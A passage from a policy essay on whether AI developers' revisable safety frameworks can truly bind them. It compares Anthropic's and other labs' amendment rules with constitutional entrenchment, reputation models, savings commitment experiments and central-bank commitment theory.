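Law professors John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied to Posner and Vermeule in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003). They argue that a majority that imposes a two-thirds rule on its successors is changing how the Constitution says laws are made, and should have to use Article V to do so. Such a rule also prevents voters from getting the law repealed by electing a new majority. A debt can leave the next Congress with less money, but that Congress keeps its full power to legislate about what remains. This distinction seems to answer part of Posner and Vermeule's argument from existing practice, though a long contract can leave a successor with little practical freedom.

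John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport made a different criticism in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003). They worried that a bare majority about to lose power would entrench whatever it liked. They argued that a rule should be hard to repeal only if it was equally hard to pass, because a measure that wins broad support is more likely to be good. A threshold that Larkfield's board adopted by four votes to three, but that took five votes to repeal, would fail their test.

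Companies face a version of the same problem, but they can more easily create rules that rank above ordinary policy. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors generally cannot amend the certificate of incorporation without a shareholder vote. A safety threshold written into the certificate would therefore bind the board, unless shareholders also wanted to release the model and voted to change the threshold. Safety frameworks are usually company policies, which rank below the certificate.

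### How four developers amend their frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) has the most explicit amendment rule of the four frameworks below. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's mission. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta describe their 2025 texts, and later editions may differ.

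| Framework | Who decides | Who is consulted | Notice of a change | Can an outside body refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Long-Term Benefit Trust | New text published by the day it takes effect, with a log of changes | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | No notice period; review at least once a year | No |
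| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | The company, with no separate amendment vote set out | Internal governance bodies | No notice period | No |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (2025) | The company, with no separate amendment vote set out | Internal teams, with outside experts on some threats | No notice period | No |

None of these procedures requires a supermajority or a delay, makes thresholds harder to change than other provisions, or protects any clause from amendment. Anthropic's promise to publish changes does not guarantee outsiders time to object, because the new text can appear on the day it takes effect. Anthropic also keeps a log of changes, which is more than some developers offer. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of twelve developers' frameworks, found nine files that companies had replaced with altered text under the same web address or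 version label. California law now requires large developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version, with a justification, within thirty days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest equivalent in the table to a second chamber. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the Trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, which gives it considerable indirect influence over the board's votes on amendments. Dissolving it would require all seven co-founders and a majority of the voting shareholders. The Trust is therefore much more firmly entrenched than Anthropic's thresholds. Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a dispute over safety the founders and employees might combine to neutralise the Trust's control.

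The policy gives the Trust a veto in one important case. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports explaining why it thinks its models are safe enough to develop and release. If a decision to go ahead depends largely on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. But the board can amend the policy, including the clause that grants this veto, after only consulting the Trust. On the text alone, the board could remove the veto over the Trust's objection and then approve the report. Anthropic could close this gap with double entrenchment, by requiring the Trust's consent to any change in the Trust's own powers, without making the thresholds any harder to revise.

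### Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

A developer may not need to amend its framework, because deciding that a model falls just short of a threshold has the same effect on that release as raising the threshold. Frameworks are often worded loosely enough to allow this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

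Anthropic's policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer the job of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The same officer helps to propose amendments and, with the chief executive, gives final approval to the risk reports. The board must vote on an amendment, but an ordinary risk report goes to the board and the Trust only after the two executives have approved it. It is thus easier to reinterpret the policy through a risk report than to amend it, and reinterpretation leaves no entry in the log of changes.

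Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy updates page that, in its first year under the policy, it had replaced the autonomy tests named in the original text without amending the policy, although one reading of the text required an amendment. It believed the new tests were better, and it rewrote the policy in October 2024 to remove the ambiguity. In February 2026 it ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that such rulings had become "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

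The current version of that threshold looks numerical but requires considerable judgement. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, with automated research plausibly accounting for much of the increase. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double that rate, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic must compare the actual rate with both the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate it had sustained without much help from AI, and neither baseline is easy to establish.

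Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and again in July 2026. On its website, Anthropic described the April change as a minor clarification, but the policy's change log listed "some substantive changes" meant to better reflect the original intent. The July version settled a question raised in discussion by specifying that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. That may well be a sensible reading of a rule aimed at runaway acceleration, but it also narrowed the conditions that would trigger the rule, shortly before the company had to apply it.

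The application came that autumn. METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A threshold of 2 falls inside that range. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report, the company appeared to have crossed it, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

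On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on current models. A document dated the day before had concluded that Anthropic's newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. But because the rule can be met by expectation alone, the same wording might have supported a ruling some months earlier or later.

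Anthropic ruled against itself nine days before its shares began trading, when it had an obvious reason to prefer an answer that would attract less attention, so it would be a mistake to treat this as evasion. But outsiders cannot easily judge the timing, because the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The timing also matters under the policy, because a model counts as "highly capable" once Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic must obtain an outside review for such a model when it has heavily redacted the public risk report. If it rules that a model falls short, it has no duty to obtain a review unless the Trust asks for one.

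The earlier inequality therefore needs another term. If i is what it costs the developer to adopt a convenient reading of the evidence, the commitment holds only when

G < min(b, r, i).

Suppose Larkfield doubly entrenches its 10 percent threshold, so that revising it now costs 600, while breaching it still costs 500. Its testers put the new model at 20 percent, with a margin of error that includes 9 percent. If the directors can declare the result inconclusive at a cost of 30, they will release the model, which is worth 100 to them, without changing the written threshold.

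## The case that a revisable commitment can still bind

Defenders of revisable thresholds can accept that a commitment holds only when breaking it, revising it or reading the evidence conveniently would each harm the developer more than going ahead would benefit it. But they deny that a developer can revise a commitment with little harm to itself. Karnofsky has written that the idea behind safety frameworks never needed ironclad promises, only that companies would find it embarrassing to miss a standard they had publicly linked with safety and would work hard to avoid that embarrassment.

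### What a company can lose by changing its promise

Suppose Larkfield's board raises its threshold from 10 percent to 30. The vote is easy, but Larkfield has spent two years telling officials and journalists that 10 percent was the right place to stop. Its own rule requires it to publish the new page, so critics can compare the two versions and call the company hypocritical, a charge they can't make against a rival that never promised anything.

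Engineers who joined because of the threshold can resign, and some may be hard to replace. This should worry the board less if every other developer has a weaker promise, or if the engineers would forfeit valuable shares by leaving, because most may then complain but stay.

Customers and investors may have legal claims. American law forbids companies from deceiving consumers or misleading investors about things that matter to the value of their shares. A change of plan is not normally deceptive in itself, but Larkfield would be at greater legal risk if its directors had already decided to drop the threshold while its sales staff were still advertising it. The clause that lets the board amend the page helps the company in court, because readers could see that the promise might change. The law probably does more to deter a quiet or dishonest revision than an open one.

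A company also builds teams and habits around a rule. Karnofsky's example is Anthropic's requirement that its models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, when users seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers developed filters to catch such requests, and engineers built them into the products. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, or made sure partners selling access to the models ran the same filters. He says that when someone proposes loosening the system, colleagues often point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update to its published safeguards report.

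Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved this much without something like its policy, though he is unsure the result was worth all the effort. He is an insider, and nobody can observe how the same company would have acted without the policy. But if he is right, Habryka's argument is weaker, because it assumes that leaders will want the same thing with or without a commitment. If staff have spent two years preparing the safeguards, these may be nearly ready when a model reaches the threshold, and a shorter pause is easier for leaders to accept.

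### Why constitutions hold with nobody above them

Constitutional lawyers face a larger version of this puzzle. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson, 2011) asks why a popular president who commands an army would obey a constitution that stands in his way. James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, feared that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. Pointing to the courts does not solve the problem, because we still need to explain why powerful people obey judges who have no army. An amendment rule raises the same difficulty, since it protects nothing unless people respect it.

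Levinson concludes that formal entrenchment is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a rule hard to change in practice. People can ignore or reinterpret an entrenched text, as Japan's cabinet did with Article 9, and some ordinary laws are politically very hard to repeal. Congress could abolish Social Security, the American state pension, by passing a normal statute, but the pension has created millions of recipients who would fight to keep it.

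Several mechanisms can protect a rule in this way. People who would each prefer a different rule may keep the existing one because fighting over its replacement would leave them all worse off. Political parties and lobby groups learn to work within the existing rules, and much of what they learn would be useless under new ones. Some rules increase the number or power of their own supporters, as when a country extends the vote to people who will then oppose losing it. People also get used to an old rule and stop thinking of it as something they could change.

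Similar forces could act on Larkfield. Its testing team gains a budget, a manager and a seat in release meetings, and it would lose some of that influence if the company dropped the threshold. But the sales department and the number of shareholders who expect new products are growing too. Powerful groups outside a government can resist a change to the country's rules, while a company's board may face resistance only from its own employees, whom it can overrule or dismiss.

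Levinson also suggests, more tentatively, that procedures for making decisions last longer than particular decisions. He imagines a university department whose members disagree about whom to hire. They may accept an appointments committee's choices, even when most of them dislike a candidate, because each faction expects to win some later appointments and none wants to fight over every one. A procedure governs many decisions whose outcomes nobody yet knows. A promised pause has none of these advantages when the time comes to carry it out, because it places one large, obvious burden on the people who can cancel it.

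If this theory is right, we would expect a developer to keep its reports and review bodies longer than its promise to pause. Anthropic's 2026 revision fits, because the company removed the unconditional pause commitment and expanded its reporting. But reporting is also much less burdensome than pausing, which would explain the choice without this theory.

A rule's age can be misleading evidence of its strength. As Levinson points out, laws against murder have lasted because almost everyone still agrees with them, so their survival does not show that they would be hard to repeal. Similarly, if a company's threshold has stood for three years without any model coming near it, its survival is weak evidence of what the company will do when one does.

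Moral conviction may also help a commitment bind. In a reply to Levinson, the law professor Josh Chafetz argues that some constitutional commitment comes from people's sense that they are morally obliged to accept their community's decisions. Levinson doubts that this is enough, because people who want to do right may think something else matters more than the rule. President Lincoln put saving the Union ahead of the constitutional limits on his power, and many Americans still believe he was right. An AI company's directors could reason the same way if they thought a pause would hand the lead to a more reckless rival.

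### Reputation as a repeated game

Economists often model reputation as a game that the same players repeat. In each round, a player can gain by letting the others down, but they will then stop cooperating with it. Suppose being trusted is worth v to Larkfield in every period, because it makes hiring easier and officials more accommodating. If the company revises its promise so that it can release a model, it gains G immediately and loses v in each later period.

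A loss next year matters less to the directors than the same loss today. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight they give to the next period compared with this one. A loss two periods away then has a weight of δ², and so on. The present value of all the trust they would lose is

vδ + vδ² + vδ³ + … = vδ/(1 − δ).

The commitment therefore holds while

G ≤ vδ/(1 − δ).

If v is 10 and δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 10 × 0.9/0.1 = 90, so Larkfield will keep its promise unless breaking it would gain the company more than 90. If δ is 0.5, that limit falls to 10 × 0.5/0.5 = 10, even though the company's reputation is the same.

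In the earlier example, Larkfield stood to gain 100 from an immediate release. Directors with a δ of 0.9 would value their reputation at 90, so they would give it up and release. If they also lost 15 through resignations and wasted preparation, their total loss from the revision would be 105 and they would pause. Without those additional losses, they would need a δ of at least 100/110, or about 0.91, to pause. Even quite a patient company can therefore be close to dropping its promise.

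δ also depends on whether there will be another round. Suppose the directors would give the next period a weight of 0.9 if they were sure that trust would still matter by then, but think there is an even chance that the next model will decide the contest between developers. Their effective δ falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

| What the directors believe | δ | Largest gain that reputation can hold back (v = 10) |
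|---|---|---|
| The contest will continue, and they are patient | 0.9 | 90 |
| The contest will continue, and they are impatient | 0.5 | 10 |
| They are patient, but the next model has an even chance of deciding the contest | 0.45 | About 8 |
| The next model will certainly decide the contest | 0 | 0 |

In the last case, any gain is enough to make a company revise its commitment. The gain is also likely to be larger than usual, because a company that expects one model to settle the contest has more to win by releasing it first. This seriously weakens the case for reputation, since a model powerful enough to cross a danger threshold is more likely than most to look decisive. The commitment may therefore be weakest for the models that are most important to hold back. If outsiders foresee this, they will trust the promise less from the start, which also lowers v.

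The formula also makes reputation look like a stronger constraint by assuming that everyone permanently stops trusting the company. If half the audience thinks the revision was reasonable and keeps trusting the company, the loss falls from 90 to 45. If everyone withdraws their trust but forgives the company after three periods, the loss is only 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 24. Safety frameworks also often lack clear terms, which Levinson lists among the conditions for this kind of cooperation because people otherwise cannot agree on whether anyone has broken them.

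Concern for their reputation has not always made powerful borrowers repay. Levinson recounts a history by Douglass North and Barry Weingast in which English kings before 1688 seized property and failed to repay loans, even though they had good reason to protect their credit. Lenders became more confident once Parliament controlled the Crown's finances and judges were independent. Limiting the king's power made the state richer because the government could then borrow more at lower rates.

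### What happens when people bind themselves

Economists have tested commitment devices on savers and smokers. These experiments show whether people will accept limits on their own choices and whether they choose limits strong enough to work. They do not test promises as loose as Larkfield's, because most of the devices take some control away from the person who signs up.

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to survey 1,777 of its current and former clients. The researchers offered 710 of these clients, chosen at random, an account that locked up their deposits until a date or total the client had set. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so the lock was its main attraction, and 202 people (28 percent) opened one. After twelve months, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among all those offered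 the account than in the control group, an average of 411 pesos (about $8).

Clients could not change the terms after signing. The bank allowed exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and asked for documents such as a hospital bill. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. Ashraf and colleagues note that a client saving towards a fixed total could still have got around the restriction by borrowing the missing amount from a friend for five minutes and then withdrawing everything, though they found no sign that anyone did.

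The average hides many failures. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2015) reports that half of the 202 clients deposited nothing after the opening balance. Of the 62 who had chosen a target amount, six reached it within a year.

John's own experiment, also in the Philippines, let people choose how strongly to bind themselves. She recruited 913 people in low-income areas and gave each of them a savings plan and a free ordinary account. She then offered half of them an account that required regular deposits and charged a penalty, paid to charity, if they stopped. Clients set the penalty themselves, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos depending on their goal. She offered another quarter an account that only restricted withdrawals, and made no further offer to the remaining quarter.

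Twenty-seven percent of those offered the account with penalties opened one. By their goal dates, about 130 days later on average, people offered this account had saved 585 pesos more than the control group, while those offered the account with restricted withdrawals had saved 148 pesos more. But 55 percent of those who opened an account with penalties defaulted and paid the penalty, typically about a day's wages. Four in five clients had chosen the smallest penalty allowed. Almost everyone either stopped after the opening deposit or finished the plan, which John takes as evidence that bad luck was not the main cause of the defaults. She thinks many clients knew they had a problem with self-control but underestimated it, so they chose a penalty too small to keep them saving.

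She also describes a Philippine experiment by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010), in which smokers put money into an account and lost it to charity if they failed a nicotine test six months later. The offer raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points. Among those who accepted it, 66 percent failed the test and lost an average of 277 pesos, while the successful quitters had put in an average of 1,080 pesos. Smokers who were already likely to succeed may have been willing to risk more, so this difference doesn't show that larger stakes made people quit.

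The best evidence that a revocable promise can bind comes from an American pension scheme, Save More Tomorrow, which Ashraf and colleagues describe for comparison. Employees agreed in advance to save part of their future pay rises but could change their minds. Most left the arrangement alone when the rises came, and participants' saving rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of their income over 40 months. They had chosen to join, so they may have been keener to save than their colleagues. Staying in also took no effort, while leaving required them to act. A developer partway through an eight-month pause is under much more pressure to act, because its staff are waiting and its rivals are releasing models.

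Other differences make it risky to apply these results to companies. A saver who gives in bears most of the loss, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company that released it. The directors tempted to break a promise may not be the ones who made it. The banks in these experiments held the money and applied the rules, so clients could not rewrite the terms when they regretted them, but Larkfield applies its own rules and can rewrite them.

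John's study explicitly leaves out commitments that people make to influence others. A developer may publish a framework partly to reassure regulators or attract staff, so it could deliberately choose a weak penalty, whereas John's savers seem to have chosen weak penalties by mistake. Her results are still a useful warning that a company's willingness to adopt a commitment is poor evidence that it is strong enough, even when the company sincerely wants to keep it.

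### Who relied on Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's February 2026 revision is at least a partial test of how much a company loses by changing such a promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes much of the public argument, with statements from both sides and his own criticism.

Habryka's account of what employees told him is the most detailed claim of reliance. He says he raised the subject with them repeatedly because he thought the company had already broken an earlier promise not to advance AI capabilities. They disputed that promise but stood by the policy, and some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Ruben Bloom, who has worked on LessWrong, similarly says that employees in 2022 cited the earlier promise to him as a reason to worry less about the company, and that the scaling policy took its place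 after Anthropic abandoned that promise.

The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh charged that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. He thought it plausible that the commitments had also helped attract investors, but could not confirm it.

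Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this. He wrote that the company's early text and many statements by its staff had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they turned out to be, which he said showed "pretty poor judgement", including his own. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He disagreed about regulation, saying that the voluntary commitments were meant to make similar laws more likely. He would not discuss fundraising, except to note that Anthropic's first major round came before the policy existed.

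People on both sides agree that the promise reassured outsiders and helped with hiring. But, as Karnofsky noted, few people have named a decision that depended on it. Mowshowitz says people made major life choices because of what they believed Anthropic had promised, but he is referring to the frontier promise.

The loss of trust is easier to see. Soon after the revision, Thomas wrote that the new policy "committed" Anthropic to a form of reporting. Habryka objected to the word and said the company should call the reporting an intention. Mowshowitz agreed. If many people now hear Anthropic's promises as statements of intent, its next promise will gain it less, the kind of loss v represents.

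Not everyone reacted this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, said he had never believed in the policy, so Anthropic had no trust to lose with him. Some outside researchers thought the company was right to change course. Mowshowitz still gave Anthropic credit for standing up to the US Department of War in a separate dispute. He expected more from a stand a company takes today than from a promise about what it will do later.

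For reputation to deter a company, people must be willing to punish even a revision that they consider sensible. Otherwise its leaders can expect forgiveness whenever they have a good argument for the change. Habryka, for example, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted people to hold the company to account for breaking its word. Mowshowitz saw public anger as the old policy's means of enforcement, and complained that Karnofsky had treated that anger as a further reason to avoid hard commitments.

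The anger may also have discouraged other developers from making safety promises, if they saw it the way one reader did. That reader replied to Mowshowitz that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which the reader thought had never taken safety seriously.

The revision brought unflattering coverage in the *Wall Street Journal* and *TIME*, but none of the critics Mowshowitz quotes names an employee who resigned over it, a customer who left or an investor who sued. Anthropic's revenue doesn't show whether the revision hurt the business, because nobody knows how the company would have done if it had kept the promise.

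The revision was slow. Thomas says Anthropic's staff could read early discussion of a policy like the new one in January 2025, more than a year before the company adopted it. Karnofsky considered the change urgent and wished it had happened much faster. Thomas attributes the delay partly to drafts that took a very long time to finish, so at most some of it reflects how hard the old commitment was to change.

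Anthropic's decision to revise its policy puts a rough upper limit on what its leaders expected to lose by doing so. They must have expected to lose less than they would by keeping the old policy, and Karnofsky believed that meeting that policy's future security requirements could have meant pausing for years. Concern for reputation would rarely hold a company to a promise that demanding. Anthropic might have kept its promise if the pause had been only weeks long, but its choice in February 2026 is no evidence either way.

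## The case for keeping thresholds revisable

Karnofsky defends the February 2026 revision by arguing that the old promise was a bad one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", and that people should judge a revision on its merits even when it loosens a rule. He still wants revision to meet some resistance, though less than this one did. A rigid promise makes the wrong thing harder to do later if its writers foresaw the future well, and the right thing harder if they did not. He thinks the people who wrote the first safety frameworks, himself included, misjudged several important things.

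### What Karnofsky thinks went wrong

The 2023 design assumed that tests would eventually show a model to be dangerous, early enough to prevent harm and clearly enough to persuade governments to act. But in May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this situation a "grey zone" and expects developers to spend a long time in it. If a pause commitment takes effect as soon as a company enters the zone, the company has to stop long before it can convince anyone else of the danger.

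The safeguards had a similar fault, in that they were designed around what would make the risk low in principle, with less attention to what a company could do in the time available. Karnofsky had assumed that companies would push back on impossible demands, or that somebody would "figure something out". He also doubts that the rules set the right priorities, because they directed a lot of effort towards protecting model weights from theft, possibly at the expense of many small, dull improvements to general security. He now prefers ambitious but achievable targets, and gives the example of a runner who goes faster when trying for a personal record than when trying for a world record.

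None of this explains why Anthropic dropped the pause itself, because a company could replace a badly chosen safeguard with a better one and still promise to pause until the replacement was ready. Karnofsky gives two further reasons that bear more directly on the pause.

One argument for revisable thresholds is that a developer is tempted not to declare that a model has reached a threshold when doing so would seriously disrupt its work. Under the old policy, ruling that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have stopped Anthropic's work for years. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable rulings. Making the promise harder to breach or revise would only have given the company more reason to look for a convenient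 reading.

Anthropic's ruling against itself in November 2026 fits this account. According to GovAI, the main consequence of crossing the automated research threshold under the new policy was a duty to pursue goals in the company's own safety roadmap, so the admission was much less burdensome than it would have been under the old rules. But the temptation exists only because the people who interpret the tests would also bear the burden of a pause. Having somebody else interpret the tests would also reduce the temptation, and would let the company keep the pause requirement.

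His other reason concerns rivals. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds that in the political climate of early 2026, a lone pause would have made the company look deluded and helped its competitors recruit staff and raise money. He thinks a company has more influence when it is winning, much as a chess player in a strong position is better placed to offer a draw. He does not rule out a lone pause in future, but he doubts that anyone can specify in advance when it would be wise.

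### The three options GovAI compares

In GovAI's commentary, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund compare three options Anthropic had. It could keep the pause commitment and honour it, and fall behind as a result. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause in its old policy to go ahead anyway, which would give it an incentive to argue that its models added little to the danger, even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures. They prefer the third option because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to make a promise it will not keep.

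They had disliked the revision at first, and they kept several of their worries. Dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They think a report that admits to high risk while defending a release will not cause the scandal that a broken pause would have. Other companies may copy the weaker promise without the reports that Anthropic introduced to make up for it. Those reports still rely mostly on Anthropic's account of itself.

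The comparison leaves out a narrower promise. Larkfield might be unwilling to stop for years but willing to stop for three months while specialists test a model. Williams and Freund suggest something similar when they say Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases especially capable models. It would be dishonest for a company to make promises it does not expect to keep, but Larkfield might expect to keep a promise to pause for three months.

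### Whether later judgement is worse judgement

The story of Ulysses assumes that the earlier decision is the better one. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejected this assumption for constitutions in works including *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998). The philosopher János Kis sets out Waldron's objections in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009) to answer them.

Ulysses at the mast is out of his mind and wants something he would reject both before and after. A legislature that disagrees with its constitution's framers is rarely in that state. People disagree about justice in good faith, and the balance of opinion shifts over the years. Waldron sees no reason to treat the earlier majority's opinion as the community's real view and the later one as a lapse. If the worry is a brief panic, a delay would address it without preventing a majority from changing the rule. He also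 points out that Ulysses' crew carried out one exact instruction, whereas judges must interpret abstract principles, so a community that relies on judges hands them part of the decision.

Larkfield's board could make much the same argument. If it votes to raise the threshold from 10 to 30 percent, it may be acting on two years of evidence about what amateurs can do with a model's help. Anyone who calls the vote weakness of will is assuming that the first board chose the right figure.

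Kis accepts that communities differ from Ulysses in these ways, but he thinks they can still have good reason to bind themselves. They need a procedure that is more likely than the alternatives to reach correct decisions. People who disagree about almost every decision may still agree on which procedure this is, because some evidence about a procedure does not depend on its results. His example is the choice between an elected parliament and direct votes on every law. One voter among millions has almost no chance of changing the outcome, so they have little reason to study the question. A member of parliament has a vote that might matter, as well as the time and staff to prepare for it. Someone can prefer the parliament for these reasons without thinking that voters are irrational.

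The same test works for Larkfield. With a finished model in hand and a rival six weeks from release, its directors are badly placed to judge what the threshold should be, and we can see this even if we don't know whether 10 or 30 is the better figure. So Kis's reply supports giving the decision to people in a better position, or making the directors take it at a calmer time, but not fixing the number permanently.

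Waldron defends the right of citizens to change the laws they live under, so part of his case does not apply to companies. When Larkfield's directors raise the threshold, most of the people they expose to the risk have no vote on the board.

### How strict a rule should be

Economists have studied the trade-off between commitment and flexibility most closely in central banking. A government can raise employment for a while by surprising people with inflation. People learn to expect this and set their wages accordingly, and the result is higher inflation with no extra jobs. A rule forbidding inflation would solve the problem, but it would also stop the bank from softening the effects of an unforeseen shock, such as a jump in the price of oil.

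Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. A simplified version of his model shows how much more. Let a be the weight the banker gives to avoiding inflation, where society's own weight is 1. Let k be the strength of the temptation to push up employment, and σ² the variance of the shocks that hit the economy. Leaving out a constant that the banker cannot affect, society's expected loss is

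k²/a² + σ²(a² + 1)/(a + 1)².

The first term is the loss from expected inflation, which falls as the banker becomes stricter. The second is the loss from the shocks, which rises once a exceeds 1, because a strict banker does too little to protect employment. With k = 1 and σ² = 4, the figures are as follows.

| Weight on avoiding inflation (a) | Cost of expected inflation | Cost of shocks | Total |
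|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as society's | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.22 | 2.47 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 2.50 | 2.61 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The best banker is somewhat stricter on inflation than society is. With these numbers, a banker who cares only about inflation does worse than one who shares society's preferences. Rogoff's general result is that the best weight on inflation is higher than society's but finite.

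Susanne Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, improved on this by letting the government overrule the strict banker if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times the penalty outweighs what the government would gain, so it leaves the banker alone and the commitment holds. After a very large shock the government would accept the penalty, and the banker, foreseeing this, gives way just enough to avoid being overruled.

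Lohmann's price corresponds to r, the cost of revising. Her result suggests that r should be high enough to outweigh the profit from an ordinary release, but low enough that Larkfield would still revise to escape a badly mistaken pause. However, a high r still allows revision whenever the decision-maker wants it strongly enough. In Lohmann's model, that happens when a shock has made the strict policy harmful to society. Larkfield's board might want the change just as much because its AI model is unusually profitable, and it would revise in that case too.

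### When rigidity costs more than it saves

A rough way to compare fixed and revisable thresholds is by the expected harm each time a pause is triggered. Let p be the chance that the pause is a mistake, and L the harm a mistaken pause does, including any lead lost to less careful rivals. If Larkfield can never revise its threshold, it always pauses, and the expected harm is pL. If it can revise the threshold, assume that it always corrects a mistaken pause but has a chance m of talking itself out of a justified one, which does harm D. The expected harm is then (1 − p)mD.

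Take L = 10, m = 0.5 and D = 20.

| Chance that the pause is a mistake (p) | Rigid rule, pL | Revisable rule, (1 − p)mD | Cheaper rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.7 × 0.5 × 20 = 7 | Rigid |
| 0.7 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3 | Revisable |

The two rules do equally well when p = mD/(L + mD), which here is 10/20, or 0.5. Much of the dispute between Karnofsky and his critics fits into this formula. He thinks early thresholds were likely to trigger mistaken pauses, so his p is high, and that a lone pause would give others the lead, so his L is high too. People who fear a catastrophe think D is very large. If D is 200, the rigid rule does better until p passes 0.91. People who distrust the company's leaders think m is high. If the leaders would wrongly go ahead only one time in ten, the revisable rule would do better, at the original D of 20, whenever p was above about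 0.17.

Karnofsky's point about temptation changes the rigid rule's expected loss. Suppose the directors cannot revise the threshold but persuade themselves 40 percent of the time that the model has not reached it. At p = 0.3, the rule now produces fewer mistaken pauses, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.8, but it also misses some justified ones, which adds 0.7 × 0.4 × 20 = 5.6. The total is 7.4, slightly worse than the revisable rule's 7.

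The formula also gives a reason for caution about who argues for revisable thresholds. If Larkfield bears all of L but only a tenth of D, because the harm falls mostly on outsiders, its own expected losses at p = 0.3 are 3 under the rigid rule and 0.7 under the revisable one. It would sincerely prefer to keep the threshold revisable even though society would be better off with a rigid one.

### What an escape clause has to say

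An escape clause is meant to combine the benefits of both rules. Trade agreements often contain one. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that such clauses make agreements last longer, provided that governments incur a penalty for using them. If the penalty is too small, governments suspend the agreement all the time, but if it is too large, a government under heavy pressure may abandon the agreement altogether.

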